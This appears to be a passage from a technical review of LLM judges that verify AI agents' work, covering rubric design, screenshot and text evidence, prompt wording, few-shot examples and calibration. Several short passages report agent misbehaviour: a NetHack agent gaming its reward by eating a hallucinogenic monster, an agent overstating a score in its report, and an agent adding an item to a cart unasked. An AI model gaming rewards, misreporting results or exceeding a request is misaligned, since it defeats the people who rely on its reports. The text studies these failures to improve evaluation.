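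2. The verifier scores the rubric a first time, using only the text of the agent's actions.
3. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. In the face wash attempt, one screenshot got 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the purchase, while the last got 0 and 10.
4. For each criterion it keeps the most relevant screenshots, five at most in a typical run, and notes what they show. If two are equally relevant, it prefers the later one.
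5. It decides which conditional criteria apply, checks the rubric's assumptions against the screenshots, and scores the rubric again. Where the agent's claims conflict with a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence.
6. It looks for side effects that the rubric didn't foresee. In one attempt, the user had only asked for a comparison of shipping options for a car part, but the agent put the part in the cart.
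7. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

A final step records what went wrong and where, but doesn't affect the scores. A trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

The first step writes the rubric without the trajectory because an early version that wrote and scored the rubric in a single call tended to produce criteria the agent had already met. Scoring the rubric twice helps to expose invented facts. For example, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. The 6.2% figure looks plausible in the agent's text, and the mistake is visible only in the screenshot.

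### Invented, cascading and conditional criteria

Rubrics written by a language model often contain requirements that the user never stated. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, the task is to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by its performers on Spotify. The table shows how an earlier rubric and the improved one scored the same attempt.

| Criterion | Earlier rubric | Improved rubric |
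|---|---|---|
| Event name, date, time and venue | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Ticket price | 0 of 1 | not included |
| Link to the event | 0 of 1 | not included |
| List of performers | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Search for an artist on Spotify | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Song titles | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Links to Spotify | 0 of 1 | not included |

Dividing the points earned by the points available gives the two process scores:

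earlier rubric: (2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ (3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 5 ÷ 9 = 0.56

improved rubric: (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83

The agent earned five points both times, but with a cut-off of 0.8 it fails under the first rubric and passes under the second. Even one invented criterion would have made it fail, because 5 ÷ 7 is 0.71.

Cascading penalties occur when a grader deducts points on several criteria for one mistake. For example, a user asked an agent to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and report the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, which is one letter longer, and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The Universal Verifier deducts points for choosing the wrong singer but not for the lookup, which was reasonable given that choice. The attempt still fails on outcome because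 the user received the wrong number.

A conditional criterion counts only if the situation it covers arises. One task was to find the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights from Singapore to Langkawi and back, or to report that there were no flights. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for checking whether there were direct flights, and 1 of 4 for the seat price. Flights existed, so all three criteria applied and the score was 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the seat-price criterion would have dropped out, and an agent that correctly reported this would have scored 9 ÷ 9. Without the conditional rule, it would have scored 9 ÷ 13, or 0.69.

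A rubric can avoid all three problems and still apply a standard that other people reject. Although the user asked the agent to buy the product, the face wash rubric requires it to stop before paying because the user hadn't explicitly authorised the payment. The experts behind AgentRewardBench failed the cereal attempt partly because the agent never completed the purchase. An agent that stopped at the checkout could therefore pass under one standard and fail under the other, even if both judges read the screenshots accurately.

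### How much of the improvement came from the rubric

Rosset and colleagues estimate that good rubric design accounted for about half of the verifier's gain in kappa during development, but call this evidence anecdotal. The lead author changed the verifier one step at a time, so the gain from each change depended on the earlier ones. Adding the rubric rules last might have produced a larger or smaller gain.

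A more controlled experiment kept the verifier's procedure fixed and changed the model that wrote the rubric. Six models scored the in-house trajectories twice, first with rubrics they wrote and then with rubrics GPT-5.2 wrote.

| Scoring model | Process false positive rate: own rubric | GPT-5.2's rubric | Outcome kappa: own rubric | GPT-5.2's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 32% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
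| o4-mini | 24% | 21% | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| o3 | 21% | 9% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 6% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29% | 12% | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 9% | 0.70 | 0.68 |

GPT-5.2's rubrics lowered the process false positive rate for all six models. Judging by the published rates, only 34 trajectories had failed on process, so GPT-5.4's false positives fell only from nine to three, but all six rates are unlikely to have fallen by chance. Outcome kappa rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than it varies between identical runs. Which model writes the rubric therefore seems to matter more for process scores, which are calculated directly from the rubric, than for the outcome verdict. Every model wrote its rubrics under the same rules against invented and cascading criteria, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of those rules.

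Rosset and colleagues also tested whether an AI research agent could design the verifier. They kept the code, deleted about 2,000 lines of prompts, and gave the design principles to Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Its verifier levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the human expert's best version. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and tightened wording to fix individual failures, whereas the expert had derived general rules from trajectories the verifier wrongly failed, such as separating minor faults from critical ones. This suggests knowing the design principles isn't enough to write good criteria, although the experiment tested only one research agent.

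### Screenshots, page text or neither

Lù and colleagues tested the effect of evidence more directly by changing only how they presented the final page to the judge. They used GPT-4o mini and the same questions throughout, and in every condition they also gave the judge the agent's actions and stated reasons.

| Evidence about the final page | Success: precision | Success: recall | Repetition: precision | Repetition: recall |
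|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% | 92.3% | 18.5% |
| Text outline only | 61.5% | 86.1% | 78.6% | 46.4% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 92.5% | 16.8% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 78.1% | 59.1% |

Precision on success was lower with both inputs than with the screenshot alone, and Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracted the judge. But the difference is only 2.4 points, and they give no error bars. With about 300 successes among the 1,106 trajectories, the screenshot judge must have passed roughly 365 attempts and the text judge roughly 420. The standard error of each precision figure is then about 2.4 points:

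standard error = √(precision × (1 − precision) ÷ number of passes)

If the two samples were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 3-point gap between screenshot and text would be nearly 7 points either way. The real margin is probably smaller because both judges scored the same trajectories, but calculating it would require knowing how often they agreed. Results from other models also give little reason to trust the gap. Screenshots raised precision by 0.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.2 for Qwen2.5-VL, and lowered it by 1.7 for GPT-4o.

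The effect on recall is more consistent. All four models recognised more of the successes with the text outline than with the screenshot, by 2.8 to 7.8 points. A developer who wants to wrongly reject fewer successful attempts has some reason to use the text, but these results don't show that either input is better for precision.

The judge given no information about the final page still had a precision of 60.7%, only 0.8 to 3.8 points below the others. A judge that passed every attempt would have had a precision of about 27%. GPT-4o mini therefore seems to have based most of its verdicts on the agent's own account, which explains why false claims in that account misled judges so easily.

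Inputs had a much larger effect on whether the judge detected that the agent had got stuck repeating itself. The judge found 59.1% of these cases without any view of the page, but only 18.5% with a screenshot. About half of the trajectories contained repetition, so sampling error can't explain a drop of 40 points. Perhaps the judge relied on the image and made less use of the list of actions, where repetition is easiest to see. A developer who chose the screenshot for its slightly higher precision on success would have made the judge much worse at detecting loops.

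### Strict and flexible instructions

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the prompt by keeping the criteria and evidence fixed. They used trajectories of coding agents, which averaged 49,400 tokens (units of text, often parts of words). The LLM judges received one trajectory and one criterion at a time and decided whether the agent had met the criterion. Two groups of people had labelled all 2,458 items in the benchmark, which also covers research reports, and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81.

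The study added one of two short instructions to the default prompt. The strict version allowed a pass only if the agent had met the criterion explicitly and completely. The flexible version accepted equivalent behaviour in a different form or order. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, on the coding trajectories, with judges listed from most to least accurate on the full coding benchmark.

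| Judge | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt. The two weakest of the six judges did change the most on average, but the strongest, Kimi K2.6, changed the third most. Another explanation is that a strict instruction helps a judge that is too lenient and harms one that is already strict. If so, no single wording would be best for every model, and a developer who switches models would need to test the prompt again.

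These changes are too large to be random variation between runs, since the judges' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.25 to 1.08 points when the prompt was unchanged. But the test used only a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding items. If failures were as common in that sample as in the full set, it contained only about 29. Balanced accuracy gives failures half the weight, so each one moved the score by nearly 2 points on average. Catching about seven more failures would account for Qwen's entire gain, so the gain could be quite different on a new set of items.

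When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a coding trajectory in one prompt, every judge they tested became less accurate, often by more than 10 points. Combining criteria made little difference on the research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens. Majority voting over repeated runs improved the scores, but most of the gain came within three to five votes.

Judges don't always apply a criterion as written, even when it is precise. In one trajectory, a user asked a coding agent to reveal a secret key. The agent refused but mentioned a hidden rule from its instructions. The criterion was whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing those instructions, but the judge passed the agent because it had protected the key. In other cases, judges added requirements that weren't in the criterion.

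### When only the phrasing changes

An instruction to be strict changes the standard for judging as well as the wording of the prompt. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) provides an example of rewording that keeps nearly the same meaning. The researchers used Llama 2 70B to judge events in NetHack, a dungeon game. The model compared pairs of short on-screen messages, such as "The door opens", and chose the one that indicated better play. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used its output, together with the game's own reward, to train an agent.

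Repeating the process with a reworded prompt made no significant difference on the task of getting a high score, but the agents behaved completely differently on the task of finding a character called the oracle. With the original prompt, the agent learned to eat a hallucinogenic monster, after which it could mistake another creature for the oracle and trigger the reward. With the reworded prompt, it learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the oracle, as intended.

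The experiment measured the agents' behaviour, not the judge's agreement with people, so it can't show which wording produced better judgements. It also used an old model that received single messages instead of whole trajectories. But it shows that a small change in wording can have no visible effect on one task and a large effect on another.

Klissarov and colleagues also deliberately changed the prompt's meaning. Telling the model to prefer agents that maximise their gold led to 106% more gold than a prompt without that instruction. Telling it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills, but telling it to prefer going down the dungeon led to only 17% more descents.

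Larger studies of wording use single chatbot responses and similar text. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions that made the same request. It compared each judge's agreement across the two wordings with its agreement with itself on an identical prompt:

cost of rewording = agreement on the identical prompt − agreement across wordings

Without this correction, a study would count changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the wording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four types of task, and on two of them the effect exceeded the study's declared threshold for a meaningful change. Judgements were least stable when judges chose a grade on an ordered scale, perhaps partly because a judge with five possible answers has more ways to change its answer than one that answers yes or no.

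*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that changing the prompt template reversed the preferred response in 5 of 20 cases. The cases came from only ten questions, each given to two judges. Even if all 20 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reversal rate would run from 11% to 47%.

A judge's verdict can also stay the same when it should change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept health conversations and responses fixed but reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with responses from Gemma and 32.2% with responses from LLaMA. A perfect judge might not reverse every verdict, because a response that neither recommends nor advises against a treatment fails both versions of a criterion. Still, rates this low suggest that the judge often relied on a general impression of the response.

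Reordering the options can reverse a judge's preference, according to 2024 research cited in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025). *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes testing for such biases on trajectories by damaging a copy of a correct trajectory, for example by giving a tool the wrong input, and having the judge choose between the copy and the original. Because the correct choice is known, researchers can check whether the judge changes its answer when the trajectories swap places, or prefers the longer one regardless of what the extra steps achieve.

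In the OSWorld-Pro tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, longer reasoning improved verdicts on whether a step completed a sub-goal but worsened those on feasibility. This is the closest evidence on reasoning, but the experiment changed a model setting, so it doesn't show how asking for reasoning in the prompt would affect verdicts.

### Why a tuned prompt needs new trajectories

Small changes to a prompt can alter the verdict, so developers usually try many versions and keep the one that agrees best with human labels. That version scores best partly by luck, so its score overstates how well it agrees with human raters.

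The Universal Verifier's outcome kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs on the in-house set. If a developer tested 32 equally good prompts once each, all with a true average of 0.64, you would expect the best result to be about two standard deviations higher, at roughly 0.70. The expert's 32 versions weren't equally good, since the first had almost no agreement with people. But luck of this size could explain the whole gap between the final verifier's average of 0.64 and its best runs near 0.7.

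The research agent made this kind of mistake when Rosset and colleagues had it continue from the expert's prompts. In its sixth run, it gave the outcome judge the rubric score and let the judge fail an attempt that scored at least 95% only for a specific critical fault. Kappa rose, and the agent kept the change. In the ninth run it changed nothing and got a kappa of only 0.64, which showed that the earlier result had been lucky. It had also rejected the changes from its eighth run because kappa fell, but it kept them in the tenth run after correcting the baseline.

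Averaging several runs removes this kind of luck, but a prompt can still overfit the trajectories used to tune it. The research agent added a rule that certain faults, such as approximate walking times and price symbols, were always minor. Together with a test of whether a reasonable user would find the output useful, the rule corrected more than ten wrongly failed attempts. The set contained only about 81 successes, so the false negative rate fell by at least 12 percentage points. The rule would have no effect on tasks that don't involve such details, and it could excuse a serious error when a user has to catch a train. A second agent checked that the prompts didn't contain memorised test examples, but that check wouldn't catch a general rule that happens to suit only these tasks.

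The developer therefore needs labelled trajectories that were not used to choose the prompt. Lù and colleagues split theirs by task, with 51 tasks for development and 300 for testing. Several agents attempted each task, so if attempts at the same task appeared in both sets, a prompt could do well in testing by fitting details of that task.

The Universal Verifier was tested separately on the Browserbase set, where its kappa with the annotators' blind labels was 0.39, down from 0.64. Overfitting may explain part of the drop, but the tasks, the annotators and possibly their standards also differed. Measuring overfitting alone would require the in-house experts to label new attempts by the same agent on new tasks from the same benchmark. Labelling attempts by other agents would then show whether the prompt also works for them. Each new set stops being an independent test once the developer uses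 its results to revise the prompt.

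## What few-shot examples do

A judge's prompt can include a few trajectories that someone has already scored, which are called few-shot examples. A prompt without any is called zero-shot. Examples are most promising when a user can recognise good behaviour but can't easily define it. Someone who wants a robot to put a glass down gently may not be able to specify how hard a bump is too hard, but can point to one attempt that was fine and one that wasn't. An example video can also show the judge what a failure looks like from a particular camera. Spilled nuts, for instance, may appear as only a few specks beside a plate.

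Other standards are easier to write down. If a judge keeps passing agents that leave the cereal in the cart without ordering it, a line in the rubric requiring a completed order should fix the problem. That line takes up far less of the prompt than a scored trajectory would.

### GPT-3 as a source of rewards

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, introduced the idea of using a language model's answers as the reward for training an agent, with at most a few examples to convey what the user wants. They used GPT-3 and built the prompt from four parts:

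1. a description of the task
2. the user's objective, given either as examples or as a description
3. a text version of what the agent just did
4. a question about whether that behaviour meets the objective

A short program turned the answer into a reward of 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".

Kwon and colleagues first tried this on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. After a rejection, neither player gets anything. They trained an agent to respond to offers on behalf of imaginary users with different standards. One user rejected any offer below 30% of the money, and another any offer below 60%. Others rejected unfair offers below $10 or below $100, or any split that wasn't exactly equal.

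The prompt didn't include these rules. It contained either ten labelled decisions or one with a short explanation. For comparison, Kwon and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same decisions. With ten examples, the network and GPT-3 were about equally accurate. With one, GPT-3 stayed accurate while the network got worse, but the network couldn't take the explanation as input. Removing the explanation from GPT-3's prompt lowered its accuracy by about 32 points.

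A little arithmetic shows why the explanation mattered so much. Suppose the offers in the examples are spread evenly between 0% and 100% of the money, and the user's threshold is t (as a fraction). After n examples, the judge knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between the highest rejected offer and the lowest accepted one. The average width of that gap is:

average gap = (2 − tⁿ⁺¹ − (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (n + 1)

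For a threshold of 30%, ten examples leave a gap of about 18 percentage points, and one example leaves a gap of about 71. A single labelled offer therefore gives almost no information about the user's threshold, unless the user also explains it.

### Named objectives and negotiating styles

The second test used four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and gave GPT-3 no examples. The prompt listed a game's four possible outcomes and named an objective, such as the greatest total welfare or equal rewards for both players. GPT-3 then had to define the objective and pick every outcome that met it. It scored zero if it included any wrong outcome.

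GPT-3's accuracy averaged 61%, compared with 19% when the prompt didn't name an objective. The improvement was 48 points with the usual pairing of moves and rewards but 36 points when Kwon and colleagues scrambled the pairing, so GPT-3 may have partly relied on having seen these famous games before. The researchers had also tuned the prompt's wording on one of the four games.

The third test, DealOrNoDeal, was a longer task in which an agent called Alice negotiated with a partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls for up to 100 turns. Each valued the items differently. Alice had to learn one of four styles: versatile (never repeating a proposal), stubborn (always repeating the same proposal), competitive (ending with more points than Bob) or push-over (ending with fewer). The prompt contained three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation.

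The table gives averages over each game's objectives. The baseline is the small network in the Ultimatum Game and DealOrNoDeal, and the prompt without an objective in the two-player games.

| Game | Examples | Labels: GPT-3 | Labels: baseline | Agent: GPT-3's rewards | Agent: baseline's rewards | Agent: true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 1 or 10 | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
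| Two-player games | none | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 3 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the two-player games, the agents were more accurate than the rewards they were trained on, because an agent needs to learn only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 had to reject every wrong one. In DealOrNoDeal, the network needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match the accuracy GPT-3 reached with three. Their labelling accuracy was similar for the versatile style, but the network answered "no" 96% of the time, when only about 70% of the negotiations weren't versatile. An agent that almost never receives a reward has little to learn from, and the agent trained on the network's labels did much worse than the one trained on GPT-3's.

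The table can't show whether examples work better than a description, because Kwon and colleagues didn't test any game with both, and the two-player games had a harsher scoring rule. The accuracy figures also measure agreement with rules that the researchers wrote, not with human raters.

Ten people took part in a pilot study. Each chose or made up a negotiating style, such as "polite" or "ambitious", then picked three negotiations from a list of ten and gave each a label and an explanation. Kwon and colleagues trained one agent on these examples and another on the same examples with the labels flipped. Users rated how well each agent matched their style from 1 to 5, giving the first an average of 3.72 and the second 1.56. The labels clearly affected what the agents learned. But an agent trained to do the opposite of what the user wants is a weak comparison, and the study had no agent trained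 only on the name of the style.

GPT-3 was much weaker than current judges, so its accuracy is a poor guide to theirs. When Kwon and colleagues replaced it with the older GPT-2, labelling accuracy fell by 15 points and the agents' accuracy by 49. A model from 2026 may well recognise a stubborn negotiator without examples. Examples would still help to convey a personal standard, because no model can tell from the word "unfair" whether a particular user's limit is 30% or 60%.

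### Robot videos as examples

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced GVL, the method that estimates a robot's progress from shuffled frames, and tested whether examples improved it. Each example was another shuffled video with a progress value for every frame, equal to the share of the video that had elapsed, as with ReWiND's successful videos. The examples could show the judge what progress looks like, but they contained no human opinion of how well the robot did.

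The main test covered 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, with two expert videos of each. GVL, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, had a median value-order correlation of 0.12 without examples. One example of the same task raised the median to 0.37 and the share of videos with a positive correlation from just over 60% to 90%. Ma and colleagues tried up to five examples on 13 of the tasks, and the average correlation kept rising as they added more.

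The examples didn't have to show the same robot or even the same task, and videos of people doing the task by hand also helped. An example from a different task helped less than one from the same task. Ma and colleagues suggest that it mainly showed the model the answer format and a general notion of progress, which a newer model might get from the instructions alone. One example also improved the results from all four of the robot's cameras, including those on its wrists, which supports the idea that a judge can learn from examples what a task looks like from an unusual angle.

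A test of success detection is more relevant than value-order correlation, which doesn't measure agreement with people. Ma and colleagues ran a robot policy 1,000 times on each of six simulated tasks, with roughly 50% of attempts succeeding. They classified an attempt as successful if GVL's scores followed the order of the frames closely enough.

| Examples | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
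| None | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| One | 75% | 85% | 70% |

Ma and colleagues describe this as an improvement on every measure, although recall fell by a point. The gain was in rejecting failures, even though the example demonstrated how to do the task. The published figures imply that GVL wrongly passed about 29% of failures without an example and between 12% and 18% with one. The second figure is a range because the published figures don't fit a success rate of exactly 50%.

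### Adding failures to the prompt

In 2026, Tian and colleagues put failures into GVL's prompt instead, to test whether this would bring its ranking of RoboArena attempts closer to human evaluators' ranking. They ran GVL on GPT-5 this time and added three kinds of material to the prompt cumulatively.

| Material in the prompt | Change in ordering accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of common failures | little or none |
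| Descriptions and frames from videos of real failures | about 8% better on simple tasks such as picking and placing |
| Descriptions, frames and a score for each step | about 10% better on pouring and tool use |

A language model wrote the descriptions by condensing the evaluators' comments into a list of typical failures for each task. Tian and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 has trouble connecting a sentence such as "fails to release the object" to how that failure looks on a particular robot. Videos helped on the simple tasks because the failures are easy to see once the judge has seen examples of them. In pouring and tool use, a robot can seem to be doing well until it makes a mistake such as dropping the wiper, and the judge improved only when the examples also showed when and how far the score should fall.

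Nobody had scored the RoboArena videos step by step, so Tian and colleagues had to create those scores:

1. They took a pair of attempts for which a human evaluator had chosen the better one.
2. They had GVL score both attempts ten times, with enough randomness that the scores varied.
3. They added up the step scores each time to see which attempt came out ahead.
4. They kept a set of scores that agreed with the evaluator, and used the scores of the worse attempt as the example.

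This filter is weak. If GVL picked the winner by tossing a coin, there would be a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) that at least one of ten independent tries agreed with the evaluator. The evaluator's choice also applies only to the total. A set of scores could pass because it falls when the robot drops the wiper, or because it is slightly too low throughout. The step scores therefore come mostly from GPT-5, with one human choice for each pair.

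A more serious problem is that the examples may have come from the test set. Tian and colleagues describe creating scores for pairs from the evaluation tasks. They say they removed from the test the attempt that provided the goal image for Dopamine, another judge in the study, but they describe no such step for GVL's examples.

If the evaluation included the example attempts, some of the gain could come from GPT-5 recognising a video it had already seen with a low score. Each task had between two and six attempts. In a task with n attempts, each attempt appears in 2/n of the possible pairs, which is a third of the pairs for six attempts and all of them for two. Removing the example from a task with two attempts would therefore leave no pairs to test.

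The gains on the hardest tasks also come from only 30 pouring tasks and 47 tool-use tasks. If each task contributed one independent pair and accuracy was about 60%, the standard errors would be about 9 and 7 points. The actual errors are probably smaller, because some tasks had more than two attempts and the same pairs were scored with and without examples. Even so, a 10% gain is still uncertain.

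The experiment also doesn't show that failures make better examples than successes, because it didn't test successful videos alone, which had helped in Ma and colleagues' tests. Ordering accuracy wouldn't show whether the examples had made the judge too harsh overall. Tian and colleagues tried to prevent excessive harshness by instructing GPT-5 not to assume that the listed failures had occurred.

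### How many examples, and which ones

More examples helped in GVL's tests, at least up to five. In the Ultimatum Game, one explained example worked about as well as ten unexplained ones, so explaining an example may be a better use of a user's time than labelling more. Explanations also mattered most when Kwon and colleagues varied the prompt for the stubborn style in DealOrNoDeal. GPT-3's accuracy fell from 97% with the original prompt to 93% when they used different negotiations, 91% on average when they replaced "stubborn" with a synonym, and 79% when they changed or removed the explanations.

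The mix of successes and failures could also influence a judge, which may treat the share of successes among the examples as the share to expect from the agent. In terms of odds:

odds of success = strength of the evidence × expected odds

Suppose a trajectory contains evidence that is four times as likely in a success as in a failure. If half the examples are successes and the judge takes that as the base rate, it starts with odds of 1 and ends with odds of 4, a probability of 80%. If the agent really succeeds only 5% of the time, the correct odds are 4 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.21, a probability of 17%. Balanced examples would make the judge far too generous to a weak agent, and examples that are mostly failures would make it too harsh on a strong one.

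Kwon and colleagues tested GPT-3 on different negotiations using three new sets, one balanced, one with only "yes" labels and one with only "no" labels. Accuracy averaged 93%, so it must have been at least about 79% for each set, and GPT-3 clearly wasn't just repeating the label it had seen. But whether Alice keeps making the same offer is easy to check, and examples could have more influence on a vaguer judgement, such as whether a robot was careful.

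There is less evidence on how the order of examples affects judgements. Kwon and colleagues mention earlier findings that language models give too much weight to the end of a prompt, which would make the last example the most influential. Neither they nor Ma and colleagues tested this by rearranging their own examples. A simple test is to run the judge twice on the same labelled trajectories, reversing the examples the second time, and count how many verdicts change.

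### Long trajectories and other kinds of agent

Examples take up a lot of space in the prompt. GVL reduces each video to 30 frames, so five examples add 150 images. Computer tasks are longer. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 53 steps per task, Claude Sonnet 5 took 109 and MiniMax M3 took 201. At one screenshot per step, three MiniMax examples and the attempt being judged would come to about 800 images, and most of the models they tried as judges couldn't accept even one full trajectory. With the coding trajectories Peng and colleagues used, a prompt with three examples would be close to 200,000 tokens long.

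Shrinking images would make room for examples but could make the judge less accurate. Wang, Gu and colleagues gave their simple judge of phone agents different numbers of screenshots at roughly the same total cost. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy was 91.2% with 16 screenshots at a quarter of full resolution, and 86.6% with 192 at a sixty-fourth. The extra screenshots came from the attempt being judged, not from examples, but a developer who shrank every image that much to fit examples in could lose several points of accuracy before the examples added any. Developers could instead save room by using short excerpts, as Tian and colleagues did for their failure videos.

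It isn't clear whether judges of web, phone or tool-using agents need examples. Wang, Gu and colleagues varied the screenshots, page structure and the agent's stated reasoning, but not examples. The judge prompt for computer tasks in *AJ-Bench* (2026) has five general guidelines, such as being impartial and looking for errors, but no scored trajectories as examples. Neither study shows whether examples would have helped.

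Some of these judges' errors have a simpler remedy. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent and inserted a fault into one step. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that received only the request and the reply had the same input as for the correct run. A 14-billion-parameter model judging this way flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, and must have flagged the correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It must also have received the steps, so the improvement came at least partly from the extra information.

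Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference between the two rates:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

This would also be a good way to test few-shot prompts. Examples of failure could make a judge flag more faults only because it flags more of everything. Both shares would then rise, and the difference between them would stay the same.

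## What calibration means for a judge's scores

A judge can rank trajectories correctly and still give each one the wrong score. Researchers use "calibration" to describe how far the scores can be trusted, but they mean three different things by it.

Calibration usually means that a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated judge gives each of 100 trajectories a 70% chance of having succeeded, about 70 of them should have succeeded.

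Calibration can also mean that a judge uses a grading scale the way people do. A grade of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, so it can only be compared with the grade that people gave. GPT-4 ranked some robot responses in much the same order as people did, but its ratings averaged 1.8 points higher on a five-point scale. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) found that different models assign different severities to the same coding-agent failures.

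Finally, some researchers call a judge calibrated if its average confidence is no higher than the true success rate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that a coding agent's fix was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the fixes passed the benchmark's tests, a gap of 38 points.

If a judge's confidences match the true success rates, they are neither too high nor too low on average. But a judge can be right on average and still be miscalibrated. Suppose a judge gives half of the trajectories a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, and that 70% of the high-scored ones and 30% of the low-scored ones succeed. The average confidence and the overall success rate are both 50%, but the high scores are 20 points too high and the low scores are 20 points too low.

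### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidences are from frequencies. It sorts trajectories into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of successes:

ECE = Σ (trajectories in the bin ÷ all trajectories) × |average score − share of successes|

Suppose a judge scores 100 trajectories, and every trajectory in a bin has the same score:

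| Bin | Score | Trajectories | Successes | Share of successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The ECE is (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 5 = 0.18. Because the judge scores too high in every bin, the ECE equals the difference between its average score (0.50) and the success rate (0.32).

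The Brier score needs no bins. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and averages the squared errors:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

Here it is 0.21. In this example it splits exactly into two parts:

average of (score − share of successes)² = 0.038

average of share × (1 − share) = 0.172

Better calibration can remove the 0.038, but the 0.172 remains because each bin mixes successes and failures that the judge scored the same. A judge that gave every trajectory 0.32 would have a Brier score of 0.218, and the judge in the table does only slightly better. Its scores clearly carry information, but its overconfidence cancels most of the benefit.

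ECE is unreliable in small samples. With 20 trajectories in a bin, the share of successes varies by chance, and every deviation raises ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated judge with the scores in this table would typically have an ECE of about 0.07. ECE also depends on how many bins the researcher chooses.

### Ranking and calibration can come apart

Suppose two judges score a batch of trajectories, half of which succeed. Judge A gives every failure 0.70 and every success 0.90, while Judge B gives every trajectory 0.50.

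| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| ECE, with five bins | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Judge A ranks attempts perfectly but is badly calibrated. It has the same Brier score as Judge B, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between attempts. A developer therefore can't tell from the Brier score alone which of these faults a judge has.

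Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a case similar to Judge B in *VLAConf*. They tested ways to estimate, partway through an attempt, whether a robot policy would succeed at simulated household tasks. The estimates express the policy's own confidence rather than an outside judge's verdict, but the measures work the same way. The table gives results for a policy that succeeded about 91% of the time. Ordering accuracy in the table compares successes with failures, and most papers call it AUROC.

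| Method | ECE | Brier score | Ordering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 50.0% |
| Linear model trained on successes and failures | 0.056 | 0.072 | 73.1% |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 87.6% |

The constant guess has by far the lowest ECE but can't identify any failures. A low ECE is easy to get when a policy nearly always succeeds, so it means little unless the paper also reports a ranking measure.

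### Where a confidence comes from

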